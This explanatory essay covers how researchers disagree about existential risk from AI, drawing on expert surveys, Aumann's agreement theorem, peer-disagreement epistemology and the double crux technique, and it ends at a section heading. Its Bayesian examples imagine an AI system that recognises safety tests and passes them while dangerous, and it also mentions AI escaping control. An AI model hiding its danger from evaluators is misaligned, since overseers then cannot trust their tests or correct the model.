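# How researchers who disagree about existential risk from AI can find their cruxes, track their views and recognise real agreement

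## What do researchers disagree about, and how far apart are they?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The most discussed route is loss of control, in which AI systems become more capable than their makers and pursue goals that nobody intended, and nobody can stop them. In other scenarios, people cause the catastrophe, for instance through a war or an engineered disease that AI made possible. The main question is whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and by when.

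Researchers who have read the same papers and used the same models give very different estimates of existential risk from AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects public estimates that include 99.9% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, 46% from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning. Other experts put the figure at effectively zero. Researchers are usually divided into a concerned camp, which puts a high probability on an AI-caused existential catastrophe this century, and a sceptical camp, which puts a low one. There is no agreed threshold between the two, and many sceptics still consider the risk too high, since even a 1% chance of everyone dying is a lot. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, noted that the online argument had begun to turn tribal, with people calling each other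 "doomer" and "accelerationist".

A list of such numbers is a poor measure of the gap, though. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists three recent estimates in a footnote. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, gave more than 10% for extinction within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50% and named no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown.

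These are answers to three different questions. Suppose Hubinger's figure is exactly 10%. If he thinks the danger passes once the first very capable systems are safely in place, his figure for 2100 might be 11%. If he thinks the risk stays at 10% per decade, it is about 54% (1 − 0.9^7.4, with 7.4 decades remaining). Readers can't work out Williams's overall estimate without knowing how likely he thinks regulation is. Press coverage can also drop or change a forecast's date. CBS News' headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) left out Hubinger's time frame of a decade. The data journalist Amanda Shendruk, in a column attacking the number, quoted the time frame correctly but then restated it as "by 2030".

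### A probability for something that can happen only once

Shendruk's more serious objection, in Shendruk (2026), *Stop trusting the extinction math*, is that estimates of extinction risk have no record to rest on. Rain forecasts are based on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash are based on a century of flights. She therefore calls the extinction number "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that averaging many hunches yields just another hunch. Her objection raises the question of what an estimate of 10% means.

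A researcher's probability of an AI catastrophe is a credence, a number for how strongly that person believes it will happen. Someone with a credence of 10% is as confident of the catastrophe as of drawing a red ball, blindfolded, from an urn where ten of the hundred balls are red. Bets, which philosophers often use to explain credences, work badly here because nobody could collect on a bet that everybody dies.

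Critics can already check whether a person's credences are consistent. Someone's probability of extinction by 2050 should not exceed their probability of extinction by 2100, and their probability of extinction should not exceed their probability of "extinction or permanent disempowerment" by the same date. Forecasters can also be tested on one-off events, such as elections and treaties, by checking whether about one in ten of the claims they put at 10% came true. Superforecasters are generalists with a measured record of high accuracy on short-range questions of this sort. Nobody has a record on questions that run to 2100, so researchers dispute how far the skill carries over.

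Shendruk relies on the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters of AI extinction have no special knowledge, evidence or models that would make their hunches better than anyone else's. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object on sociological grounds that asking AI researchers for a probability treats them as having privileged access to the future and hides how varied and unsure they are. On the other side, Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, accepts that no frequency exists but argues that analysis is still possible, because researchers can study mechanisms and test components. He says a credible forecast must clearly define the event, state its assumptions and specify which observations would change it.

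The objection holds against anyone who presents 10% as a measurement, but it is much weaker against using numbers to find out where people differ. Two researchers who both say "a real risk" would not notice that one means 1% and the other 50%. Once they give the numbers, they can see that they expect different things, and somebody can ask what evidence would change each one's mind.

### Two snapshots from 2026

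The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for leaders in the field of existential risk. In February 2026, before that year's meeting, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to publish their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Nine of them said 70% or more, which pulled the mean above the median. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and the middle half fell between 14% and 50%.

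The second snapshot comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, a group of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere whom Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, set up to question every month. (Narayanan, the critic of extinction forecasts, is one of the report's authors; the panel's purpose is to collect precise forecasts that can turn out false.) Its ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Forecasters considered a catastrophe, related to AI, that within five years kills more than one in ten of the people living when those years began. They answered for a world of slow progress, where AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers, and for a world of rapid progress, where by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's answers, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting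 Major Risks from AI*, were these:

| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Several factors distort the gap between the Summit's 25% and LEAP's 10% or 2%, some making the disagreement look larger than it is and others making it look smaller.

The outcomes that LEAP and the Summit used overlap but are not the same. A pandemic designed with AI that kills a fifth of humanity, after which the survivors rebuild, counts only for LEAP, while a future in which machines permanently hold all the power but nobody dies counts only for the Summit. Neither LEAP's outcome nor the Summit's is quite an existential catastrophe in the sense of extinction or unrecoverable collapse.

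Then there are the conditions. The Summit figure is a person's overall view, while each LEAP figure assumes a speed of progress. To turn LEAP's figures into an overall view, a forecaster has to weight each one by the chance of its scenario:

P(catastrophe) = P(slow) × P(catastrophe if slow) + P(rapid) × P(catastrophe if rapid)

If we assume for simplicity that these two worlds are the only possible ones, a person who thinks rapid progress is 10% likely and accepts the median expert's figures for 2100 arrives at 2.8%. Someone who accepts the same figures but thinks rapid progress is 90% likely arrives at 9.2%. The second estimate is more than three times the first, even though the two people agree on exactly how dangerous each world would be.

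The samples differ too, and this may matter most. Most people who work on existential risk have already decided that it deserves their careers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (March 2026) gives a rough idea of how much the choice of sample can matter. Organisers of a public event on the subject at Harvard asked their audience a question, adapted from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, about the chance of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The researchers' median was 5%, while the audience's median before the event fell in the 40–60% bin. The paper attributes the difference to an audience that chose to come, and also to a small change of wording, the use of bins instead of free numbers, and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys, though how much each contributed is unknown.

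Sceptics who decline a survey can skew its sample as easily as believers who choose to take it. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers invited to take that 2023 survey. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that he read the questions and declined because he thought they took the existential-risk perspective for granted, so the survey's median doesn't include his answer.

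Even the word "catastrophe" doesn't refer to the same scale of harm in every study. In June 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gathered the judgements of 272 experts. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a catastrophe in that study means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. LEAP's threshold of a tenth of humanity is over 800 million deaths. One LEAP question does use a $100 billion threshold (or at least 50 deaths), but for a smaller kind of event. The median expert thinks such an event is 62% likely by 2050 and the median superforecaster 70%, so superforecasters are, if anything, more pessimistic than experts about harm of that size.

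### Facts, definitions, values and what to do

Two people who disagree about AI risk may disagree about any of four things, only one of which is the probability of an event.

Disagreements about facts concern what will happen, such as how fast AI will progress and whether a disaster of moderate size will frighten governments into action before a larger one. LEAP's forecasters split on the second question. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some expected warning events to bring protective rules before deaths could reach a tenth of humanity. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found another factual split when they interviewed 25 researchers in 2025 for *AI Researchers’ Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Most expected AI to take over more and more of AI research, but the academics were more doubtful than the people at the leading companies that explosive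 growth would follow. Timing probably explains less of the disagreement about risk than one would guess. Among the Summit's respondents, those who expected human-level AI sooner gave higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in timing account for about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates.

Much of the disagreement at the Summit was about definitions. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% and gave a significant additional chance of permanent disempowerment. Another would not call it disempowerment if humanity's considered preferences still shaped the future, even if no present-day humans were around. A third wondered how much control most people have over their daily lives even now. These respondents could have identical expectations and still give different numbers, a problem that is easy to fix by writing a better question.

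People who agree on what will happen can still disagree about how bad it would be, or how much risk is tolerable, because their values differ. Some Summit respondents thought that a future run by successors who share human values might not be a loss. On risk tolerance, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% of the national security practitioners it asked put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for pushing to maintain US leadership in AI. Because each respondent used their own threshold, two officials who assign the same probability to catastrophe could answer differently. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, an essay by a writer on the concerned side, attributes much of the dispute to different views of the burden of proof. According to the essay, many machine-learning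 researchers have no confident belief that things will go well, but treat a good outcome as the default until they see overwhelming evidence against it. This is one side's description of the other and should be read with some caution, but it identifies a difference that comparing forecasts would not reveal.

Researchers who agree on everything else can still disagree about what to do, and researchers who disagree about the level of risk can support the same policy. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. The statement gives no risk estimate, so someone who puts the risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 60% could both sign it. Nearly all the people Field and colleagues interviewed favoured transparency measures, but they split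 over whether regulatory red lines were a good idea. At the Summit, a group whose median risk estimate was 25% leaned very slightly towards *fewer* resources for preventing takeover by misaligned AI, and strongly towards more for preventing humans from seizing power with AI's help.

In mid-2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, and only 3% named existential risk. This result shows researchers' priorities, but it is easy to misread as showing how likely they think extinction is. A researcher who thinks extinction is 5% likely and misinformation is certain may reasonably write "misinformation".

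### Crux, convergence and attrition

A claim is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would also change their mind about the main question. For example, a couple are arguing over whether to buy a house. She is against it because she believes the roof is rotten, but she would agree to buy it if a surveyor showed her that the roof was sound, so her crux is the claim that the roof is rotten. They may spend most of the evening arguing about the ugly kitchen, but that isn't a crux for her because a new kitchen wouldn't change her answer.

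Convergence happens when people's credences move closer together because they took in evidence or arguments. For example, one friend might guess that the drive to the coast will take two hours and another four, but after looking at the traffic map they both say three.

Attrition can look like real agreement from outside, because disagreement appears to narrow when people tire, fall silent, defer or leave. Suppose the objectors to a parking scheme leave a residents' meeting early to put their children to bed, and the chairman then records that the room agrees, although nobody has learned anything new about parking.

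Summary figures can change when different people answer a survey, even if no one changes their mind. In an invented example, five researchers hold credences of 2%, 5%, 20%, 50% and 60%, so the median is 20% and the range is 58 points. If the two lowest stop answering surveys, the median rises to 50% and the range narrows to 40 points. Experts would seem to have become more worried and closer to agreement. If the two highest left instead, the median would fall to 5% and the range to 18 points, and experts would seem less worried.

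Funders and regulators should respond differently when evidence has changed experts' minds than when doubters have merely left the discussion. A regulator who acts only above some threshold of risk should act when evidence has moved expert opinion past it, but has no new reason to act if opinion shifted only because doubters stopped taking part. Those doubters may also have known of a flaw in an argument that the remaining group no longer hears about. Funders can choose between studies that bear on a crux, which can change somebody's answer whatever the result, and studies of points that wouldn't change anyone's answer. A researcher who would drop a question because the field seems to agree needs to know whether anyone ever answered it.

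## Should people who share their evidence end up agreeing?

Suppose Alice and Bob each think there is a 10% chance that a new AI system would deceive its makers. Alice then sees a test result that is four times as likely from a deceptive system as from an honest one. Bob sees a different result, unconnected with hers, that is three times as likely from a deceptive system.

Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a credence given new evidence, is easiest to use with odds. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. The figures 4 and 3 are likelihood ratios, which measure how strongly a piece of evidence favours a claim. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

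| | Odds | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Both, at the start | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Alice, after her result | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Bob, after his result | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Both, after pooling | 12 to 9 | 57% |

Once Alice and Bob have told each other what they saw, both should be at 57%. Averaging their earlier figures of 31% and 25% would give 28%, which is too low because each figure leaves out the other person's evidence, and both results raise the probability. So people who reason well can agree on a figure higher than any of them held before, and agreeing on a middle figure doesn't show that they learned anything from each other.

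It matters that the two results are independent. If Alice's 31% came from two studies and Bob had read only one of them, Alice would already have all the evidence, and they should agree on 31%.

### What Aumann proved

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their credences in an event are common knowledge between them, then those credences are equal. So people like Alice and Bob can't knowingly go on disagreeing, even if they never show each other their evidence.

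A prior is what someone believes before seeing any of the evidence. In Aumann's model, it covers everything the two people might be unsure of, including how likely each test result is in each circumstance. Both starting at 10% is therefore not enough to give Alice and Bob a common prior. They must also agree that Alice's result is four times as likely from a deceptive system as from one that isn't deceptive, and agree on what every other possible result would have meant.

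Aumann also assumes that both people update by Bayes' rule. They discard the possibilities that their evidence excludes, keep the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged, and never make a mistake or ignore a result because they dislike it.

A fact is common knowledge between Alice and Bob if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. Two people who tell each other their credences, and trust each other, have common knowledge of them. Just knowing each other's credences isn't enough to guarantee that they agree. Aumann proved this with a small example, which is easier to follow when retold with boxes.

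A ball is equally likely to be in any of four boxes, and boxes 1 and 4 are red. Alice learns whether the ball is in the first two boxes or the last two. Bob learns only whether it is in box 4. Suppose the ball is in box 1. Alice knows that it is in box 1 or 2, so her credence that it is in a red box is 1/2. Bob knows only that it isn't in box 4, so his credence is 1/3. Each can work out the other's credence, but they can still disagree because Bob can't rule out box 3. If the ball were there, Alice wouldn't know whether Bob's credence was 1/3 or 1.

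Bob now tells Alice his estimate is 1/3, and she replies that hers is still 1/2. Bob could have worked out beforehand that she would start at 1/2, but he learns from her staying there. If the ball were in box 3, Alice would have inferred from his estimate that it wasn't in box 4, and she would have dropped to zero. She didn't, so Bob concludes that the ball is in box 1 or 2 and moves to 1/2.

The proof of the theorem is short. Consider all the states of the world that fit what is common knowledge between Alice and Bob. If Alice's credence is common knowledge, it is the same in all of those states, say 31%, whatever evidence she has in each. Someone with her prior who knew only that the truth was in that set would also say 31%, because an average of 31%s is 31%. By the same reasoning, if Bob's credence is 25%, someone with his prior and only that information would say 25%. But Alice and Bob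 have the same prior, so these two imaginary people would have to give the same answer. Alice's and Bob's credences must therefore be equal.

### How much talk does agreement take?

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) built on Aumann's result by studying how people reach agreement. *We Can't Disagree Forever* proved that two people with a common prior and finitely many possible pieces of evidence will agree if they take turns announcing their credences and revising them. For any number of rounds, there are cases where the two repeat the same conflicting credences until the last step and only then agree. Polemarchakis later argued, in *Rational dialogs*, that eventual consensus is the only property such an exchange must have. An observer who sees only the credences would therefore find it hard to tell a rational conversation from any other that ended in agreement.

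The agreed number isn't always the one they would have reached by pooling their evidence. A LessWrong review of the 1982 paper, also titled *We Can't Disagree Forever*, gives an example. Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private. After looking at their own die, each says there is a 1/6 chance that they rolled the same number. It is common knowledge that they agree, but if they had told each other what they rolled, they would have known for certain whether the numbers matched. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that cases like this are rare. If the dice are very slightly uneven, each person's credence reveals the number they rolled.

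In the dice example, agreement doesn't bring accuracy because each roll is useless without the other. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) proves that agreement does bring accuracy under a condition called "rectangle substitutes", which roughly means that one person's evidence becomes less valuable once the other's is available.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, suspected that the conversation might take absurdly long, which would excuse honest people for disagreeing. He found that it needn't. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), proved that two people with a common prior will come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most

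1 / (δ × ε²)

messages. To be within 10 percentage points of each other with 90% probability, they need at most 1/(0.1 × 0.01) = 1,000 messages. To be within one point with 99% probability, they need at most a million. Remarkably, the limit doesn't depend on how much the two people know.

As long as Alice and Bob are still likely to be more than ε apart, each message must shift the listener's credence noticeably. Aaronson tracked the average of the squared credence, which rises by more than δε² with each such message and can never exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

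A thousand messages is a lot for two people but not for a research field. The calculation behind each message is a bigger obstacle. Aaronson found a way for people with limited computing power to imitate perfect reasoners, but the time it needs grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), and he called it impractical. What people exchange also matters. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows that agents who tell each other which action they expect to be best can need arbitrarily many bits, even in problems that another method would settle with little communication.

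Real people would do better to exchange evidence than probabilities. To learn anything from Bob's probability, Alice has to know what he might have seen and what probability each possibility would have led him to, and he has to know that she knows. The LessWrong post *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement* points out that a single error in this chain of reasoning invalidates the rest, and that it seems much easier for people to tell each other what they know. It also notes that even honest people with a common prior may rationally disagree until the exchange is complete.

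### Is lasting disagreement dishonest?

One consequence of the theory conflicts with how people usually argue. Suppose Bob says there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice, having heard this, says 90%. Most people in Alice's place would hope to move Bob to 10% or 15%. Aaronson showed that if they have a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's next answer to be 90% on average, though it may be a little higher or lower depending on what else he knows. She has already taken his 5% into account, so she has no reason to expect his next answer to be below hers rather than above it.

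Almost nobody argues like this, and in forecasting experiments on AI risk, long discussion did little to change people's views. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, the economists Cowen and Hanson (2004) draw an unflattering conclusion. They imagine John and Mary, who both see a car speed away. John thinks it was an old tan Ford, and Mary thinks it was a newer brown Chevrolet. If Mary wants the truth, she shouldn't favour her own impression just because it is hers. If she has better eyesight, both of them should give her impression more weight. If they don't know whose eyesight is better, that is another factual question they can compare notes on.

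Cowen and Hanson argue that people keep disagreeing because they start with an unearned belief that they reason better than others. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, and another in which almost half of sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. They reject ignorance of the theory as an explanation, because academics who know it disagree as much as anyone.

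Cowen and Hanson use "dishonest" to mean that people break rules of reasoning they hold others to, not that they lie. People readily complain that a rival's high opinion of his own judgement is self-serving, but they give their own judgement extra weight on no better grounds, and usually deceive themselves about it.

They back this up with a rough calculation. Suppose one academic in ten thousand was an honest truth-seeker who understood the theory, and each of two million academics had a thousand long conversations with random colleagues. Then about ten pairs of academics should by now disagree only on a few matters such as values. Cowen and Hanson knew of no such pair.

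This is suggestive, but the evidence is thin. Cowen and Hanson rely on what they call stylised facts, and surveys of professors' vanity don't show that vanity causes any particular dispute. Two vain AI researchers could still disagree because they expect different things from the technology. Cowen and Hanson also admit that Aumann's assumption of common priors matters a great deal, since people with different priors can disagree for ever, openly and without any mistake in their reasoning.

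### Must everyone start from the same prior?

Aumann defended the common prior with the economist John Harsanyi's argument that people who had always received exactly the same information would have no rational basis for different credences. But he was cautious, noting that people who respect each other do "disagree heartily". This might count against Harsanyi, though each might also suspect the other of some systematic bias. He added that methods for reconciling experts' estimates make sense if the experts are implicitly exchanging information, but not if they simply have different priors.

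Many economists and philosophers think that priors can reasonably differ. Morris (1995) asked why economists let people differ in their tastes but not in their probabilities, when the standard theory derives both separately for each decision maker. Aaronson found that the need for long conversations wasn't much of an obstacle to agreement, and concluded that the common prior assumption was at fault. He gives the example of a five-year-old at Sunday school, whose teacher is to some extent giving the child a prior, rather than evidence for updating a prior over all possible religions.

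Hanson (2006) replies to this in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* with the best argument for common priors, which is about where priors come from. Suppose two astronomers have the same data, but one thinks the universe is finite and the other thinks it is infinite, and they put this down to different priors. If they accept that chance could just as easily have given each of them the other's prior, they can't consistently keep their different priors, because which of them got which had nothing to do with the size of the universe. To keep his prior, each astronomer has to believe that he would have had a different one if the universe had been different, and that the other's prior doesn't depend on the facts in this way. Genes can't create that dependence, because siblings have the same chance of inheriting any given gene from their parents, whatever the size of the universe.

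AI researchers can apply the same test to themselves. Suppose one trained in computer security and learned to expect any system to fail under attack, while another trained in economics and learned to expect societies to adapt. If each thinks that a different choice of degree would have given them the other's view of AI risk, they should find this disturbing. If they respond that their training taught them something true, then it gave them evidence that they can show each other.

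Aaronson accepts that some priors are more rational than others, but he doesn't think Hanson's argument forces people to share one. He says Alice can work out what she would believe with Bob's prior and still not believe it. This is a fair description of what people do, but it doesn't quite explain why Alice should trust her own prior more than Bob's, so Hanson's question is still a good one to ask in an argument. Dropping the common prior also doesn't make every disagreement reasonable. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* sets out to refute the claim that "anything can happen" without one.

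The philosopher Lederman shows in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2014) that two people can share a prior, update on it correctly, have common knowledge of each other's credences and still disagree, if they lack common knowledge that they share the prior and update correctly. Aumann's proof assumes they have this knowledge, which is a strong assumption for AI risk. If a sceptic and a concerned researcher would weigh all the evidence identically, but each suspects that the other is following a crowd, neither will learn much from hearing the other's credence.

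### What to do when an equal disagrees

The people in Aumann's theorem never misjudge their evidence, but real researchers do. If two researchers have read the same studies and reached different credences, at least one may have made a mistake. Philosophers have argued about how to respond to disagreement with an epistemic peer, meaning someone who has roughly the same evidence and is about as likely to judge it correctly.

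Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, uses the example of a restaurant bill. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out in their heads what each person owes. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. The first friend should now be much less sure of $43, even if it is right. Christensen thinks that much serious disagreement is like this, and that this is good news because disagreement gives people a chance to catch their own errors. The view that people should move their opinion towards that of a peer who disagrees is called conciliationism.

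Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends a strong version, the equal weight view, which gives a peer's conclusion as much weight as one's own. Suppose two forecasters consider each other peers and disagree on a hundred questions whose answers are not yet known. If the first is allowed to favour her own answer every time, she can conclude that she was probably right on most of them, and so that she is the better forecaster. Elga considers it absurd that she could learn this just by noticing that they disagreed.

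Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher-order evidence*, argues that the equal weight view ignores the evidence the two people started with. Suppose the published studies on some risk support a credence of 20%. Alice reads them properly and says 20%, while Bob misreads them and says 80%. On the equal weight view both should move to 50%, so Alice gives up the right answer and Bob corrects only half of his mistake. If both had misread the studies and said 80%, they would have nothing to split, and the view would treat 80% as reasonable whatever the studies showed. Kelly proposes instead that a peer's opinion is some evidence, to be weighed together with the original evidence. Philosophers use the term "steadfast" for views like this, which let people keep their credence when a peer disagrees.

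Kelly is surely right that two people can't make a bad argument good by agreeing on it. But people need a theory of disagreement only when they can't tell who is right, and his advice is hard to use then, because Alice and Bob will both sincerely say that they read the studies properly.

In *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, Weatherson (2013) describes a problem that arises when conciliationism is applied to itself. Some excellent philosophers reject the equal weight view, so anyone who accepts it should become less confident of it. Christensen told the interview site 3:16 AM that he was less confident in conciliationism than he would be if all the excellent epistemologists endorsed it, but suspected that he was still a bit more confident than conciliationism allowed.

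The rule "split the difference" is meant for peers in the philosophers' sense, who have roughly the same evidence, so a disagreement between them is mainly a sign that somebody may have misjudged it. The rule doesn't apply to Alice and Bob when each has seen a different test result. People with different evidence should first exchange it, then consider any disagreement that remains.

### Who counts as a peer?

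The camps in the AI dispute don't fit the philosophers' definition well. Superforecasters have better forecasting records but usually know less about AI, while specialists in AI risk know the arguments and the systems but mostly lack such records.

Elga thought that people often can't avoid judging the other side by its conclusions in large disputes, where one disagreement comes with many others. A concerned researcher may think that a sceptic is wrong about how fast AI will progress, whether developers can control it and how governments will react. Because he seems to her to be wrong about so much, she no longer sees him as a peer, and he reasons the same way about her. Elga uses this argument to avoid concluding that people should suspend judgement on everything their clever friends disagree with them about. However, it also gives each camp an easy excuse to ignore the other.

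Christensen argues that people should judge a rival's reliability on grounds independent of the dispute. Researchers who disagree about AI risk might compare their forecasting records on nearer-term questions, such as when a model will pass some benchmark, or check whether each can explain the other's argument accurately. These tests are useful, but passing them is only weak evidence that someone's forecasts for 2100 are reliable.

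How close two people end up depends heavily on the weight each gives to the other's judgement. Suppose a specialist gives a 25% chance of catastrophe and a superforecaster gives 1%, and each moves towards the other but gives their own judgement three times as much weight as the other's. The specialist ends at 19% and the superforecaster at 7%. The gap has halved, from 24 percentage points to 12, though neither has learned anything about AI. If they could agree on how to weight the two judgements, they would reach the same number, but they would still be compromising without knowing who had made a mistake.

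Everyday disputes are even messier. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, which discusses the philosopher Jonathan Matheson's work, notes that they involve many people over long periods, that these people share only some of their evidence, and that there is no clear way to tell who is better placed to judge. Matheson holds the equal weight view and is willing to accept its sceptical consequences. For AI risk, that would mean being much less sure than most people in either camp seem to be.

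### When the same evidence drives people apart

People sometimes move further apart after seeing the same evidence. This can be a sign of bias, but it doesn't have to be.

Carol and Dan both think there is a 20% chance that a new AI system is dangerous. The system then passes a safety test. Carol thinks a dangerous system was just as likely to pass as a safe one, so the result tells her nothing and she stays at 20%. Dan thinks a safe system had a 0.9 chance of passing and a dangerous one only 0.3. His new credence is

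(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.78 = 7.7%.

The two researchers started in agreement, saw the same result and made no errors, yet they are now 12 points apart. A third researcher might move the other way. If she thinks dangerous systems try harder to look safe, and so pass 95% of the time while safe ones pass 80% of the time, her estimate rises from 20% to 23%.

None of this contradicts Aumann, because the three researchers didn't have a common prior. They had the same credence that the system was dangerous but disagreed about what a passed test would mean. Psychologists call it belief polarisation when people with opposing views both grow more confident after seeing the same data, and many have treated it as a sign of irrationality. *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) describes cases in which two people who follow Bayes' rule should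 polarise, typically because another belief affects how each of them interprets the data.

Some disagreement between real people is also irrational. Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012), in *Diverging Opinions*, ran an experiment in which people had to form a single opinion from two kinds of information. Opinions diverged, as their model predicted, but the disagreement persisted even after people had enough information to agree. Participants discounted information they had to infer from other participants' actions, though they took account of information they saw directly. Andreoni and Mylovanov suggest that people are too sceptical of each other's decision-making. If the same holds for AI researchers, one camp will learn more from seeing the other's evidence than from hearing its conclusions.

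One further belief could explain the whole gap between Carol and Dan. Suppose they agree that a safe system passes 90% of the time, and that a dangerous one passes 90% of the time if it can recognise a test and 10% if it can't. Carol is almost certain that it can. Dan thinks there is a 25% chance, which gives him his figure of 0.3 (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1). More passed tests won't help much. If the system passes a second one, Carol stays at about 20% and Dan falls only to about 6%, which leaves them slightly further apart. But if they found out after the first test whether such a system can recognise tests, they would agree again, at 20% if it can and about 3% if it can't.

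## How do people in dispute find the question on which they really differ?

Carol and Dan, who read the same safety test differently, could resolve their disagreement by settling one question, whether the system can recognise a test. This crux was easy to see because every belief in their example was written out. Real researchers have a conclusion and many reasons for it, but often only a vague idea of which reasons matter. They can look for the crux by questioning each other, splitting an argument into parts, surveying many people, or searching through what people have already said in public.

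### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit known for its workshops on reasoning, developed a conversation technique called double crux. In *Double Crux*, Sabien (2017) says that in ordinary arguments each side hides the structure of its own beliefs and guesses at the other's, so people argue for ten minutes over a point that never mattered to their opponent. Since each person knows their own beliefs much better than their opponent does, both would save a lot of time by saying what would change their minds.

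Suppose Alice puts the risk of an AI catastrophe this century at 30% and Bob puts it at 2%. They begin by agreeing on what counts as a catastrophe, which settles some disputes. Then each looks for cruxes. Alice would drop to 5% if she believed that developers would catch weaker systems trying and failing to escape control, years before any system could succeed. Bob expects such warnings, and would go up to 20% if he didn't. They have found a double crux, a claim they disagree about and on which both their estimates depend.

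In the next step, which CFAR calls "resonating", each person imagines the crux settled each way and checks whether they would change their mind. Bob may notice that his estimate would stay at 3% even without warnings, because he also trusts governments to step in. Then warnings are not his crux, and he has to look for another. If both would change their minds, they repeat the exercise one level down and ask why they disagree about warnings. Perhaps Bob expects AI abilities to grow smoothly and Alice expects jumps, and they can look up how often past abilities jumped.

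Sabien counts it as success when both people accept the same if-then statements, even if they haven't settled the crux. Alice and Bob may still estimate 30% and 2%, but they now know what to find out.

Comparing confidence levels is a quick way to check whether a claim is a crux in the strict sense. If Alice would give up a belief on learning that the claim is false, she can't consistently be more confident of the belief than of the claim. If she is 90% sure that governments should pause AI but only 60% sure of the supposed crux, she must have other reasons for wanting a pause.

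The evidence that double crux works comes mostly from people who teach it or paid to learn it. Sabien's handbook version of *Double Crux* says that the technique "has yet to receive formal study". CFAR surveyed 124 workshop participants after they had spent about 20 minutes trying it with a partner. Of these, 49% reported finding a double crux, and on average participants rated the conversation 7.8 out of 10. The average was 8.1 among those who found one and 7.6 among those who didn't, so most of what they valued seems not to depend on finding one.

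CFAR also ran an informal comparison at one workshop. Half the group learned double crux, while the other half discussed how arguments go wrong and what a good one looks like. The instructors thought the double crux group did noticeably better at resolving disagreements afterwards. However, the other group was not instructed to turn disputes into concrete predictions, which alone could explain the difference. *Musings on Double Crux (and “Productive Disagreement”)* noted early on that the technique had hardly spread beyond circles close to CFAR, possibly because it is hard to learn without a teacher and lots of examples.

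Double crux also assumes that people can tell what would change their minds. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this assumption on language models. They had a model forecast the same event many times, then compared the forecasts in pairs to find the factual questions on which they differed. They also had a model predict these cruxes in advance. The predicted cruxes matched the actual ones less often than if the two lists had been pooled and split at random. On whether Frontier Airlines would go bankrupt, the model predicted that the forecasts would differ over the airline's cash and borrowing, but one actual crux was an accounting score of bankruptcy risk.

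People may have a more accurate picture of themselves than these models give, but they can easily make the mistake of naming the most important consideration instead of the one in dispute. For example, whether AI will become very capable matters enormously to the risk, but it can't be a double crux for two people who both expect it to.

Two people can also only find cruxes among things they have thought of. One reader of the handbook described seeing enthusiasts use the technique on a question they knew too little about, much as if people with no medical knowledge were debating whether a surgeon was cutting correctly. They looked for the answer in each other's beliefs when they should have looked it up in a textbook.

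### When there is no single crux

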